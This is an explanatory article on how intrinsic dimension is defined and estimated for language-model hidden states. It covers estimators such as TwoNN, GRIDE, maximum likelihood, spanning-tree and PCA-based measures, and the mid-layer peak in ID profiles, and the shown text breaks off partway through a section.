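# What intrinsic dimension measurements reveal about how language models represent inputs

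## Hidden states and the meaning of intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a data set is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. It can be far smaller than the ambient dimension, the number of coordinates each data point has. For example, a position on a map has two coordinates, but the distance along a road is enough to locate a driver who stays on it. Large language models turn text into vectors with thousands of coordinates. Researchers often estimate the ID of these vectors to be in the tens, but they disagree about how to interpret these estimates.

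### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts its parameters to predict the next token at each position in a text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the transformer, the standard design for such models, in plain terms. The model first replaces each token with a vector that depends on the token itself and not yet on the words around it, then passes the vector through a stack of layers. The five models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) each have 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates.

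The vector that a model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Geometrically it is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a text of 20 tokens produces 20 such points at every layer. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. In roughly the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

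where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward term transforms each position separately. After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

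These probabilities also supply a measure of how badly the model predicted. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before it appeared. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69. A token with probability 0.001, the example in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), has a surprisal of 6.9. For a text of $N$ tokens the average is

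$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) compare this average with ID estimates and note that other authors call it cross-entropy loss or log perplexity.

In these models, the hidden state at a given position depends only on the text up to and including that position, however many layers there are. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the attention step draws on that position and the ones before it, while the feed-forward step draws on that position alone. For example, "bank" has the same hidden state at every layer in "She walked to the bank and opened an account" and "She walked to the bank and slid into the river", because the two texts differ only after that word.

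Cheng and colleagues represent each text by the hidden state of its last token for two reasons. Only this hidden state can carry information about the whole text, because each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The model also uses it to predict what follows the text. However, because the model is trained to predict, details that don't help with prediction may be missing from this hidden state.

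An ID estimate needs a set of points, called a point cloud, and there are two common ways to collect one. A last-token cloud has one point per text, so it reflects how texts differ from one another. Cheng and colleagues ran 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens through a model and kept the last token's hidden state from each sequence at every layer. A single-text cloud has one point per token of the same text, so it reflects how the tokens within that text differ. Viswanathan and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens for this kind of cloud. They put typical ID estimates at around 40 for last-token clouds and around 10 for single-text clouds, so a layer's ID is ambiguous unless the kind of cloud is specified.

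### A wire and a circle

Each point on a wire bent through a room has three coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 3. But one number, the distance from one end of the wire, is enough to locate the point, so the intrinsic dimension (ID) is 1. Bending the wire further doesn't change its ID.

A circle drawn on a sheet of paper also has an ID of 1, since a single angle specifies each point, but no straight line contains the circle. ID therefore differs from linear dimension, which is the number of perpendicular axes that each account for a substantial share of the data's variance. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix, the same eigenvalues used in principal component analysis (PCA). For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the matrix has two eigenvalues, both equal to 1/2, so the linear dimension is 2.

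The gap can be much larger with more coordinates. An example is the closed curve $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 2048t, \sin 2048t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$. It has 4,096 coordinates, all with the same variance. Its linear dimension is 4,096, the maximum, but its ID is 1.

The two counts differ because ID is defined locally. A short arc of a circle is almost straight. If the arc extends a tenth of the radius to either side of its midpoint, the variance along it is about 1,500 times the variance across it, so PCA on that arc alone would find one direction. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of estimators that apply PCA to small neighbourhoods. The difficulty is choosing the threshold below which to ignore an eigenvalue.

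### Dimension as a limit

The pictures have an exact counterpart. Draw a small ball around a point on the wire, then halve its radius. The ball now holds half as much wire. On a sheet of paper the same halving leaves a quarter of the paper, and in a block of clay an eighth of the clay. In each case the mass inside a ball of radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. The pointwise dimension turns this into a definition. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it as

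$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$, and $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a data point falls inside it. The dimension at $x$ is the limit, as the ball shrinks, of the logarithm of this probability divided by the logarithm of the radius.

The ratio of log mass to log radius approaches $d$ because a mass of $c\,r^d$ gives $d + \log c / \log r$, and the second term vanishes as $r$ goes to zero, though slowly. For a wire ten metres long, with lengths in metres, the ratio is still 1.35 at a radius of one centimetre and 1.17 at a tenth of a millimetre. Comparing the masses at two radii cancels $c$ and gives 1 directly. Common estimators do something similar with the distances from a point to its near neighbours.

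Mathematicians have several other definitions of dimension, some of which count the boxes needed to cover a set or the pairs of points that lie close together. Binnie and colleagues explain that the standard definitions all agree on smooth shapes. But a finite set of points can be treated as part of a single curve, which would make its ID 1, or as isolated points, which would make it 0. Binnie and colleagues conclude that ID is a property of the distribution behind a data set, or more exactly of the region where that distribution can produce points, and not of the data set itself. The number that an estimator returns, the ID estimate, is an inference about that region from a limited sample, and it may be wrong.

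Sample size limits the linear dimension that can be measured. Any $N$ points lie in a flat space of at most $N-1$ dimensions, so one layer's hidden states for a 1,024-token text occupy at most 1,023 linear dimensions, even in a 4,096-dimensional space.

### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a shape that resembles flat space up close, as a circle resembles a line. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data with many coordinates lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the intuition for images. Random pixel values practically never form a natural picture, so natural pictures are very sparse among all possible ones. But one can always deform a natural picture slightly to get another, so they are not isolated from each other.

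The hypothesis appealed to researchers because it might explain why learning from such data is possible. Covering a line of length 1 at a resolution of 0.01 takes 100 points, and covering a $d$-dimensional cube takes $100^d$, an example from *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020). Five dimensions already require ten billion points. No conceivable data set could cover thousands of dimensions, yet neural networks learn from such data. If the data vary in only a few directions, the exponent is small and far fewer points are needed, which makes this less puzzling. In support, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite theoretical results that the number of samples needed to estimate a distribution with a standard method grows exponentially with the ID rather than the ambient dimension, even when the data only cluster around a manifold.

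Low ID probably does not fully explain how neural networks learn from limited data. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an ID between 25 and 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This is far smaller than the number of pixels in an image, but covering 25 dimensions with ten points along each would still require $10^{25}$ images. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which puts the ID of an image data set at about 50, also concludes that low ID is not enough and looks for further structure, such as changes to an image that a network can learn to ignore.

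For language, even the assumption that representations lie on a manifold is doubtful. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, examined the vectors three models use to represent their tokens and found that they form a stratified manifold, a union of pieces that can differ in dimension, rather than a single manifold. A single ID for the whole set would then combine pieces with different dimensions.

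Estimates for hidden states nonetheless tend to be low. Cheng and colleagues report values on the order of 10 in a 4,096-dimensional space. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a highest estimate across layers of about 19 to 22 in each of six models, whose ambient dimensions range from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. The estimates hardly vary with the ambient dimension, as one would expect if they reflected language rather than the size of the vectors. However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues and *Latent Semantic Manifolds* used closely related estimators, and a bias they share would also make the results agree.

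### The other intrinsic dimension

A second quantity in the literature on language models has the same name. It concerns a model's parameters, and it comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). Suppose a model has $D$ parameters with starting values $\theta_0$. Instead of training all of them, one trains a short list of $d$ numbers, $\theta_d$, and a fixed random projection $P$ spreads these over the full set:

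$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d).$$

Researchers repeat the training with different values of $d$ to find the smallest that solves the task well enough, which usually means reaching 90% of the score from full training. If full training gives 85% accuracy, for example, training only $d$ numbers must give at least 76.5%. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied this method to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a specific task. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, training about 200 numbers was enough to learn to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases.

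Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how many trained parameters the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model needs to reach a set accuracy on school mathematics problems. It needed about 1.5 million when the training solutions were computer programs, and billions when they were bare answers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on the same kind of problem by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate written solutions reached only 83%. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the training method. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) makes the general point that the measured value varies with the optimizer and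 the tolerance for error, and is not the true dimension.

Parameter ID is the number of adjustments a model needs to learn a task. Representation ID describes the shape of a cloud of hidden states, and one can estimate it on a frozen model without specifying a task. The definitions don't provide a way to compute one from the other. From here on, ID means representation ID.

In theory, an estimate of representation ID measures the limit defined above. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the usual estimators do not track that limit on hidden states. If so, the published numbers describe some other property of the cloud. Experiments can test more directly what the estimates vary with. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found higher estimates for nouns than for prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but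 their sample held more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each class, with 400 examples per word, the estimates were higher for prepositions, so the first result cannot simply be attributed to the richer meanings of nouns.

Researchers have used ID estimates to flag hostile prompts, false answers and machine-written text. Such a detector could work even if the estimates turned out not to measure dimension, but they must measure it to support the claim that a layer represents language with twenty degrees of freedom.

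## How the distances between points give a dimension

To estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer, a researcher decides which hidden states to include, measures the distances between them, and finds the dimension that best accounts for those distances. Each step involves choices, so two careful estimates for the same model and layer can differ severalfold.

### Choosing the points

The dimension of a last-token cloud measures how many independent ways texts differ when the model is about to continue them. Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora: novels, Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, books and papers. They split each set into five clouds of 10,000 to show how much the estimate depends on the sample. Sequence length seems not to matter much, since two of the models gave very similar results with 128 tokens. A drawback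 of last-token clouds is that a text's nearest neighbours may simply be texts that end in the same word.

When each cloud comes from a single text, every text has its own estimate at every layer, so researchers can compare prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues kept only texts of at least 1,024 tokens and cut each to exactly that length, which left 2,244 clouds of equal size. Otherwise, a difference in length could be mistaken for a difference in geometry.

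One can also pool the tokens of a whole data set, as *Less is More* (2025) does. A large data set can yield millions of hidden states, too many to search for neighbours, so the method takes a random sample of 7,000 sequences and then 60,000 hidden states from these. The resulting cloud reflects differences both between and within texts. Pooling suits questions about a kind of text, such as whether a model represents dialogues in fewer dimensions than encyclopedia articles.

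To study a single input, a researcher can estimate ID from only the hidden states in a reference collection that are closest to that input's hidden state. This local ID is the number of ways the input could change and still resemble the collection. It depends on the collection as well as the input. For example, a medical question has close neighbours among other medical questions but few among film reviews.

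### Two distances per point

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours.

Take one point, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be these two distances. Draw a ball around the point that reaches out to the second neighbour. Apart from the centre, the ball has exactly one point inside it, the first neighbour. If the density of points is even throughout the ball, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance that it lies within a fraction $1/x$ of the radius is then the share of the ball's volume at that distance or less. Since volume grows as the radius to the power $d$, that share is $x^{-d}$, and so

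$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}.$$

On a plane, for example, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for one point in 1,024.

The formula doesn't include the density of points. Where points are crowded, both neighbours are closer in the same proportion, so the ratio of their distances stays the same. Multiplying every hidden state by a constant doesn't change the ratio either, so one can compare layers whose vectors differ in overall length.

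Ratios near 1 indicate a high dimension. The median ratio in $d$ dimensions is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.07 in ten and 1.02 in forty. In a high-dimensional ball almost all the volume is close to the surface, so the first neighbour is usually almost as far away as the second.

To get from the ratios to a dimension, write $\mu_i$ for the ratio at point $i$. The formula above gives each ratio a probability density of $d\,\mu_i^{-d-1}$. The value of $d$ that makes all $n$ observed ratios most likely is

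$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which sum to 0.423. The estimate is 5/0.423, or about 11.8.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. The formula gives values that are too high on average. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) removes this bias by replacing $n$ with $n-1$, which lowers the estimate to about 9.5. Its formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from 3.8 to 24. With 10,000 independent ratios, the interval would extend only about 2% to either side of the estimate.

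Facco and colleagues fit a line instead. They sort the ratios and, for each one, plot the negative logarithm of the fraction of ratios that exceed it against the logarithm of the ratio itself. In theory, the points fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. The largest ratio must be left out because no ratio exceeds it, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. The remaining four points in the example give a slope of 14.2. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) writes TwoNN as the average of the slopes at the individual points, which is 12.6 here. If the assumptions hold, all these versions approach the same answer as the number of points grows.

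In practice, Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of the ratios, because a few isolated points can ruin the fit. They tested this on 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values. The estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. On a 14-dimensional cube without edges (a point that leaves on one side re-enters on the other), discarding them only changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91.

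### More neighbours

TwoNN ignores everything beyond the second neighbour. An older estimator uses more of the distances. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, treat the points around a given point $x$ as a random scatter of constant density and ask which dimension makes the distances to the first $k$ neighbours most likely. With $r_j$ as the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th neighbour, the answer is

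$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log (r_k/r_j)}.$$

This is a local ID for the point $x$. Levina and Bickel note that replacing the $k-1$ in the numerator with $k-2$ removes the bias in large samples. With that change, the standard error of a single local estimate is $d/\sqrt{k-3}$, or about 24% of $d$ with 20 neighbours. For the whole cloud, they average the estimates over all points and over every $k$ from 10 to 20.

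The method of averaging the local estimates affects the result. With $k=2$ the formula reduces to $1/\log\mu$, so the five points in the example have local estimates of 20.5, 10.5, 50.5, 5.5 and 13.0. Their mean is 20.0, well above 11.8, and most of the difference comes from the one point with a ratio of 1.02. Denti and colleagues recount that MacKay and Ghahramani identified the theoretically correct method, which is to average the reciprocals of the local estimates and then invert the result. In the example this gives 11.8 again. Schulte and Rügamer describe this as the usual way to combine the estimates, with TwoNN as the special case $k=2$.

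Denti and colleagues went on to compare neighbours that are farther apart. Their estimator is called GRIDE, for generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator. In its usual form it takes the ratio $\mu$ of the distance to neighbour $2k$ to the distance to neighbour $k$. If the density is even out to neighbour $2k$, this ratio has the probability density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu>1,$$

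where $B(k,k)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With $k=1$ this is the TwoNN formula. For larger $k$ no simple expression gives the best $d$, so a computer searches for it. The search is easy because the likelihood has a single peak.

In $d$ dimensions, the ball that reaches a point's neighbour $2k$ has about twice as many points as the ball that reaches neighbour $k$, so it should have about twice the volume and $2^{1/d}$ times the radius. The median ratio of the two radii is $2^{1/d}$ for every $k$, but the ratios vary less as $k$ grows. In ten dimensions, the middle half of the ratios lies between 1.03 and 1.15 for $k=1$, and between 1.06 and 1.08 for $k=32$.

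### Noise, curvature and the search for a plateau

The main reason to use a larger $k$ is that the dimension of real data depends on how closely one looks. A garden hose looks like a one-dimensional line from across the street, but up close one can see its two-dimensional surface. Facco and colleagues give the example of a molecule of $N$ atoms, whose shape can strictly vary in $3N$ directions, though most of these allow only tiny vibrations. They argue that a useful estimate should count only the directions in which the molecule can move appreciably.

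Noise can distort estimates made from small neighbourhoods because it adds extra directions. Changes in density can distort estimates made from large ones, and so can curvature, since a big enough piece of a curved surface no longer looks flat. Researchers therefore compute the estimate at many scales and look for a plateau, a range of scales over which it hardly changes.

Discarding data enlarges the neighbourhoods that TwoNN uses, because the remaining points are farther apart. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Random subsets of about 1,000 points gave the correct answer, 2. Larger subsets gave higher estimates because their points were close enough together for the noise to affect the distances between them. Similarly, with 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500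 images and was higher for the full set.

GRIDE changes the scale without discarding any points. Denti and colleagues compared it with TwoNN on 5,000 points from a noisy spiral with a true ID of 1. On the full data, TwoNN returned 2.99, with a confidence interval of 2.91 to 3.08. The interval reflects only sampling error, so it can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong. With only five of the points, TwoNN gave 1.7, with an interval of 0.7 to 4.4. GRIDE gave 2.70 with neighbours 100 and 200, 1.56 with 250 and 500, and 1.00 with 750 and 1,500.

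The last value is correct, but that would be hard to tell without knowing the answer, because the estimates are still falling and the 1,500 nearest neighbours make up almost a third of the data. In another experiment, Denti and colleagues found that GRIDE's estimates for cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions all fall towards 1 as $2k$ approaches the sample size. A low estimate at a very large scale is therefore weak evidence of a low dimension. They did find a plateau near 1 on a second, less noisy spiral.

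Levina and Bickel's results on real images also show how hard it can be to judge an estimate. One of their data sets has 481 video frames of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path, so its ID should be 1, but their estimate was 3.1. Another method, which counts the pairs of points within a given distance of each other, gave 3.9 or 19.7 depending on the range of distances. Levina and Bickel consider 3.1 reasonable because several basic images are needed to represent the different poses, but this is an argument about linear dimension, not ID.

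For language models, Cheng and colleagues tried powers of 2 for $k$ and picked a plateau in the estimates by eye for each combination of model and corpus. On normal text they chose values from 16 to 128, most often 32, and used the same value for all layers. Halving or doubling $k$ changed the estimates very little.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared scales on one text and chose neighbours 2 and 4 for their single-text clouds. They call this a "scaling" of 4, after the farther neighbour, whereas Cheng and colleagues name a scale after the nearer one, so their scale of 32 means neighbours 32 and 64. The two choices cover similar shares of their clouds, since the 64 nearest neighbours make up 0.6% of 10,000 points and the 4 nearest make up 0.4% of 1,024.

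The case for skipping the smallest scales is less clear for language models than for measured data. A camera adds noise to an image, but a model gives the same text the same hidden state every time, apart from rounding. A larger $k$ therefore smooths away small but real variation between texts or tokens. Choosing a plateau means ignoring that variation and measuring dimension at a chosen resolution rather than in the limit that strictly defines it.

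### Estimates for single tokens

A single ID for the whole cloud can hide differences between its parts. *Less is More* therefore applies TwoNN locally. For each of the 60,000 sampled tokens, the method finds the 128 nearest neighbours and runs TwoNN on only those points. This gives one local ID per token, and the mean of these values summarizes the data set.

The method first removes duplicate vectors, because if two points coincide, the distance to the first neighbour is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. In models that process text from left to right, duplicates arise whenever two texts begin with the same words.

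Local estimates are noisy. Even if the ratios are independent, an estimate from 128 points has a standard error of about 9%, so the estimates would vary from token to token even if the true dimension were the same everywhere. Cutting out a neighbourhood also gives it an artificial edge, where a point may lose its real nearest neighbours. In ten dimensions, about 65% of a ball's volume lies in the outer tenth of its radius, so many of the 128 points are near the edge. Facco and colleagues found that sharp boundaries distort TwoNN. The distortion matters less in a comparison of two models on the same tokens, as long as it affects both about equally.

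Viswanathan and colleagues compared their GRIDE results with those of two other local estimators, averaged over the tokens of a text. The tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimator (TLE) applies maximum likelihood to the distances between all members of a neighbourhood, not only to those from its centre. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) uses angles. It builds a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, from the centre of a neighbourhood and some of its points, then divides its volume by the volume it would have if the edges from the centre were perpendicular. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high ID. All three estimators gave qualitatively similar results. The agreement with ESS is more informative than the agreement with TLE, because TLE and GRIDE both use distances.

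### The persistent-homology dimension

Another approach uses the distances between points across the whole cloud. In this approach, a ball grows around every point at the same rate. Each point starts as a separate piece, and pieces merge when their balls touch, until only one is left. Persistent homology is a branch of mathematics that tracks which features of a shape survive as such balls grow. The dimension estimate needs only the simplest of these features, the number of separate pieces.

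The distances at which pieces merge are the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. *Lizard Brain*, a paper on the organization of complex data sets, lists the growth of this tree among the graph-based ways to estimate ID. If $n$ points fill a region of dimension $d$, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has $n-1$ links, so its total length grows roughly as

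$$L(n) \propto n \cdot n^{-1/d} = n^{1-1/d}.$$

When points lie along a wire, the shortest tree connecting them runs along the wire, so its length stays the same however many points there are. On a sheet of paper, four times as many points make the tree twice as long.

To estimate $d$, one takes random subsets of different sizes, computes the tree for each, and plots the logarithm of the tree's total length against the logarithm of the subset's size. If the slope is $s$, the dimension is $1/(1-s)$. A more general version raises each link's length to a power $\alpha$ smaller than $d$ before adding them up, and the dimension is then $\alpha/(1-s)$.

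Uneven density changes the length of the tree but, in large samples, not the slope, so this method has an advantage over estimators that need an even density around each point. However, a small error in the slope can change the estimated dimension a lot when the slope is near 1. A slope of 0.90 means 10 dimensions and 0.91 means 11, but 0.97 means 33 and 0.98 means 50. The method also combines several scales in one number, because the links get shorter as the subsets get larger.

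### Linear measures

Linear dimension depends only on the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the covariance matrix, not on neighbours. Three common methods turn these eigenvalues into a single count.

The simplest is to count how many principal components it takes to reach a set share of the variance, such as 90%. The answer depends on the threshold. The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

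$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this is exactly $D$. A tiny additional eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas a count of nonzero eigenvalues would jump by one. The entropy measure starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of the entropy:

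$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

Like the participation ratio, the entropy measure equals $D$ when $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but it gives more weight to small eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the component count at 90% is 3, the participation ratio is 2.8 and the entropy measure is 3.2.

All three come out too low when the sample is small. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a simple approximation for the participation ratio. With $P$ samples and $Q$ measured coordinates,

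$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The term $1/Q$ matters in neuroscience, where an experiment records only some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's representations, so only the number of samples matters there. If the participation ratio over all coordinates were 500, the measured value would be about 336 for a cloud of 1,024 tokens and about 476 for a cloud of 10,000 texts. Comparing clouds of different sizes without a correction could therefore produce a difference where none exists.

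The bias arises because the denominator of the participation ratio is in effect an average of squared dot products over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which is typically much larger than the other dot products. These self-pairs make up a share $1/P$ of the total, so they inflate the denominator most in small samples. Chun and colleagues average only over pairs of distinct samples, with matching corrections for the numerator and for centring the data. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. The correction is specific to the participation ratio. For other linear measures, researchers commonly recompute the value on subsets of growing size and check by eye whether it levels off.

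Chun and colleagues describe TwoNN, by contrast, as insensitive to sample size, but this is true only if the data look the same at every scale. On the noisy plane described above, adding points raised the TwoNN estimate because it brought neighbours closer together, so the noise had more effect on the distances between them.

### What the estimators assume

TwoNN and GRIDE both assume that the density is even within each neighbourhood and that the ratios at different points are independent. Both methods also need enough points for the neighbourhoods to be small.

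Viswanathan and colleagues tested the first assumption on six texts in a Llama model. Using a statistical test for changes in density, they found that density was roughly constant out to about the 20th neighbour, well beyond the 4th neighbour that they use. They also checked for the straight line that TwoNN predicts, and found it at every layer for one text. When they repeated the check with neighbours 2 and 4, the line was no longer straight, and they concluded that this case needed a more sophisticated test. However, under GRIDE's assumptions, the ratio of the distances to these neighbours exceeds $x$ with probability $3x^{-2d}-2x^{-3d}$, which gives a curve on the same axes, so the bend doesn't count against the first assumption.

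The assumption that the ratios are independent is harder to defend, because points that are close together share neighbours. In simulations, Denti and colleagues found a small but consistent error for $k=1$ and $k=2$ that shrank at larger $k$. They attribute it mainly to this overlap. In single-text clouds, the points themselves are also not independent draws from a distribution, because the model computes each token's hidden state partly from the tokens before it. The standard confidence intervals are probably too narrow for such clouds.

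Studies of last-token clouds typically use about 10,000 texts, and Viswanathan and colleagues recommend at least 500 tokens for a single-text cloud. Samples of this size keep the sampling error small, but the neighbourhoods are still large. If 10,000 points fill a ball evenly, the nearest neighbour of the point at the centre is typically about 40% of the way to the edge in ten dimensions and about 79% in forty. The 64th nearest neighbour is about 60% of the way in ten dimensions and 88% in forty. An even density is a strong assumption over such distances, which is one reason estimators tend to return values that are too low when the true dimension is high.

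## How the estimate rises and falls from layer to layer

A model's hidden states have the same number of coordinates at every layer, but their ID estimate changes with depth. The layer profile is the curve of these estimates from the first layer to the last. In many models it rises in the early-to-middle layers and then falls, forming a mid-layer peak. Several groups have found this peak in different kinds of models, but they disagree about whether the layers at the peak represent meaning best.

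### From image networks to transformers

This rise and fall first attracted attention in networks that classify images. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the ID estimate rose over the first layers and then fell progressively towards the output. Networks with lower estimates at the last hidden layer also classified new images more accurately. Neither pattern appeared in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels, or when dimension was measured with linear methods such as PCA.

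The estimate falls because a classifier has to discard everything about a photograph except what it shows. The rise is harder to explain, and *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) notes that it conflicts with a theoretical result that dimension should never increase with depth. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) suggests that the rise may come from how dimension is measured. If one coordinate of the data varies far more than the others, the distances between points depend almost entirely on that coordinate, and the estimate is close to 1. When a layer shrinks that coordinate, the others affect the distances more, so the estimate can rise even though the data vary in no more directions than before.

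In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) looked for the same shape in transformers. They studied three protein models, trained to fill in missing amino acids, and three image models, trained to predict the next pixel. They represented each protein or image as one point, the average of its tokens' hidden states, and estimated the dimension with TwoNN.

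In the protein models, the peak took up roughly the first third of the layers. Its height grew with model size, from about 20 in a model with 35 million parameters to 25 with 650 million and 32 with 3 billion. The estimate then dropped to between 5 and 7 in all three models and stayed there for more than half of the layers, although their ambient dimensions ranged from 480 to 2,560. In the last layers it climbed back to about its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this rise to the training task, which requires the model to recover specific amino acids at the end.

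The estimates for the image models peaked at similar values of 25, 28 and 32, but then fell much less, to about 22 at roughly 40% of the model's depth. In the two larger models, the estimate then rose to a second, lower peak near the end.

### The peak in language models

Cheng and colleagues made the first detailed study of the layer profile in language models. They applied GRIDE to the last-token clouds described earlier, using OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. The estimates were on the order of 10 throughout, with a clear peak in every model. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak towards the final layers, usually lower than the first but equally high in OLMo.

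These layer numbers depend partly on how the peak is defined. Cheng and colleagues place its end at the inflection point after the maximum, where the estimate falls fastest, and its start where the rising curve reaches the same height. Much of the downward slope therefore counts as part of the peak, which matters for the dispute about where meaning is represented.

The peak was lower for novels than for Wikipedia or the Pile, but it began at nearly the same layer. It also appeared in Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, and it was higher in larger models. Its height increased much more from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters than from 6.9 to 12 billion, and neither increase was proportional to the change in ambient dimension. The peak was much lower when the words of the texts were shuffled. Untrained models had no peak, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

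Two later studies found similar shapes with different methods. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* covers six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. In each model, the estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. The peaks were between 23 and 30 with Levina and Bickel's estimator, compared with 19 to 22 with TwoNN. The Levina and Bickel estimates fell to between 11 and 17 at the last layer.

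However, these clouds contained about 1,800 hidden states per layer, taken from every token position in a sample of Wikipedia passages, and TwoNN works at a much smaller scale than the one Cheng and colleagues chose. The shape of the profiles is therefore more comparable than their height. The shape appears despite these differences, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one particular set-up.

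The other study, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, covers 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions on exam subjects, news topics, sentiment, grammar, and cause and effect. Each question gave one point, the model's representation of the last token before the answer. Every prompt ended with the same word, so differences in the last word could not affect which points were neighbours.

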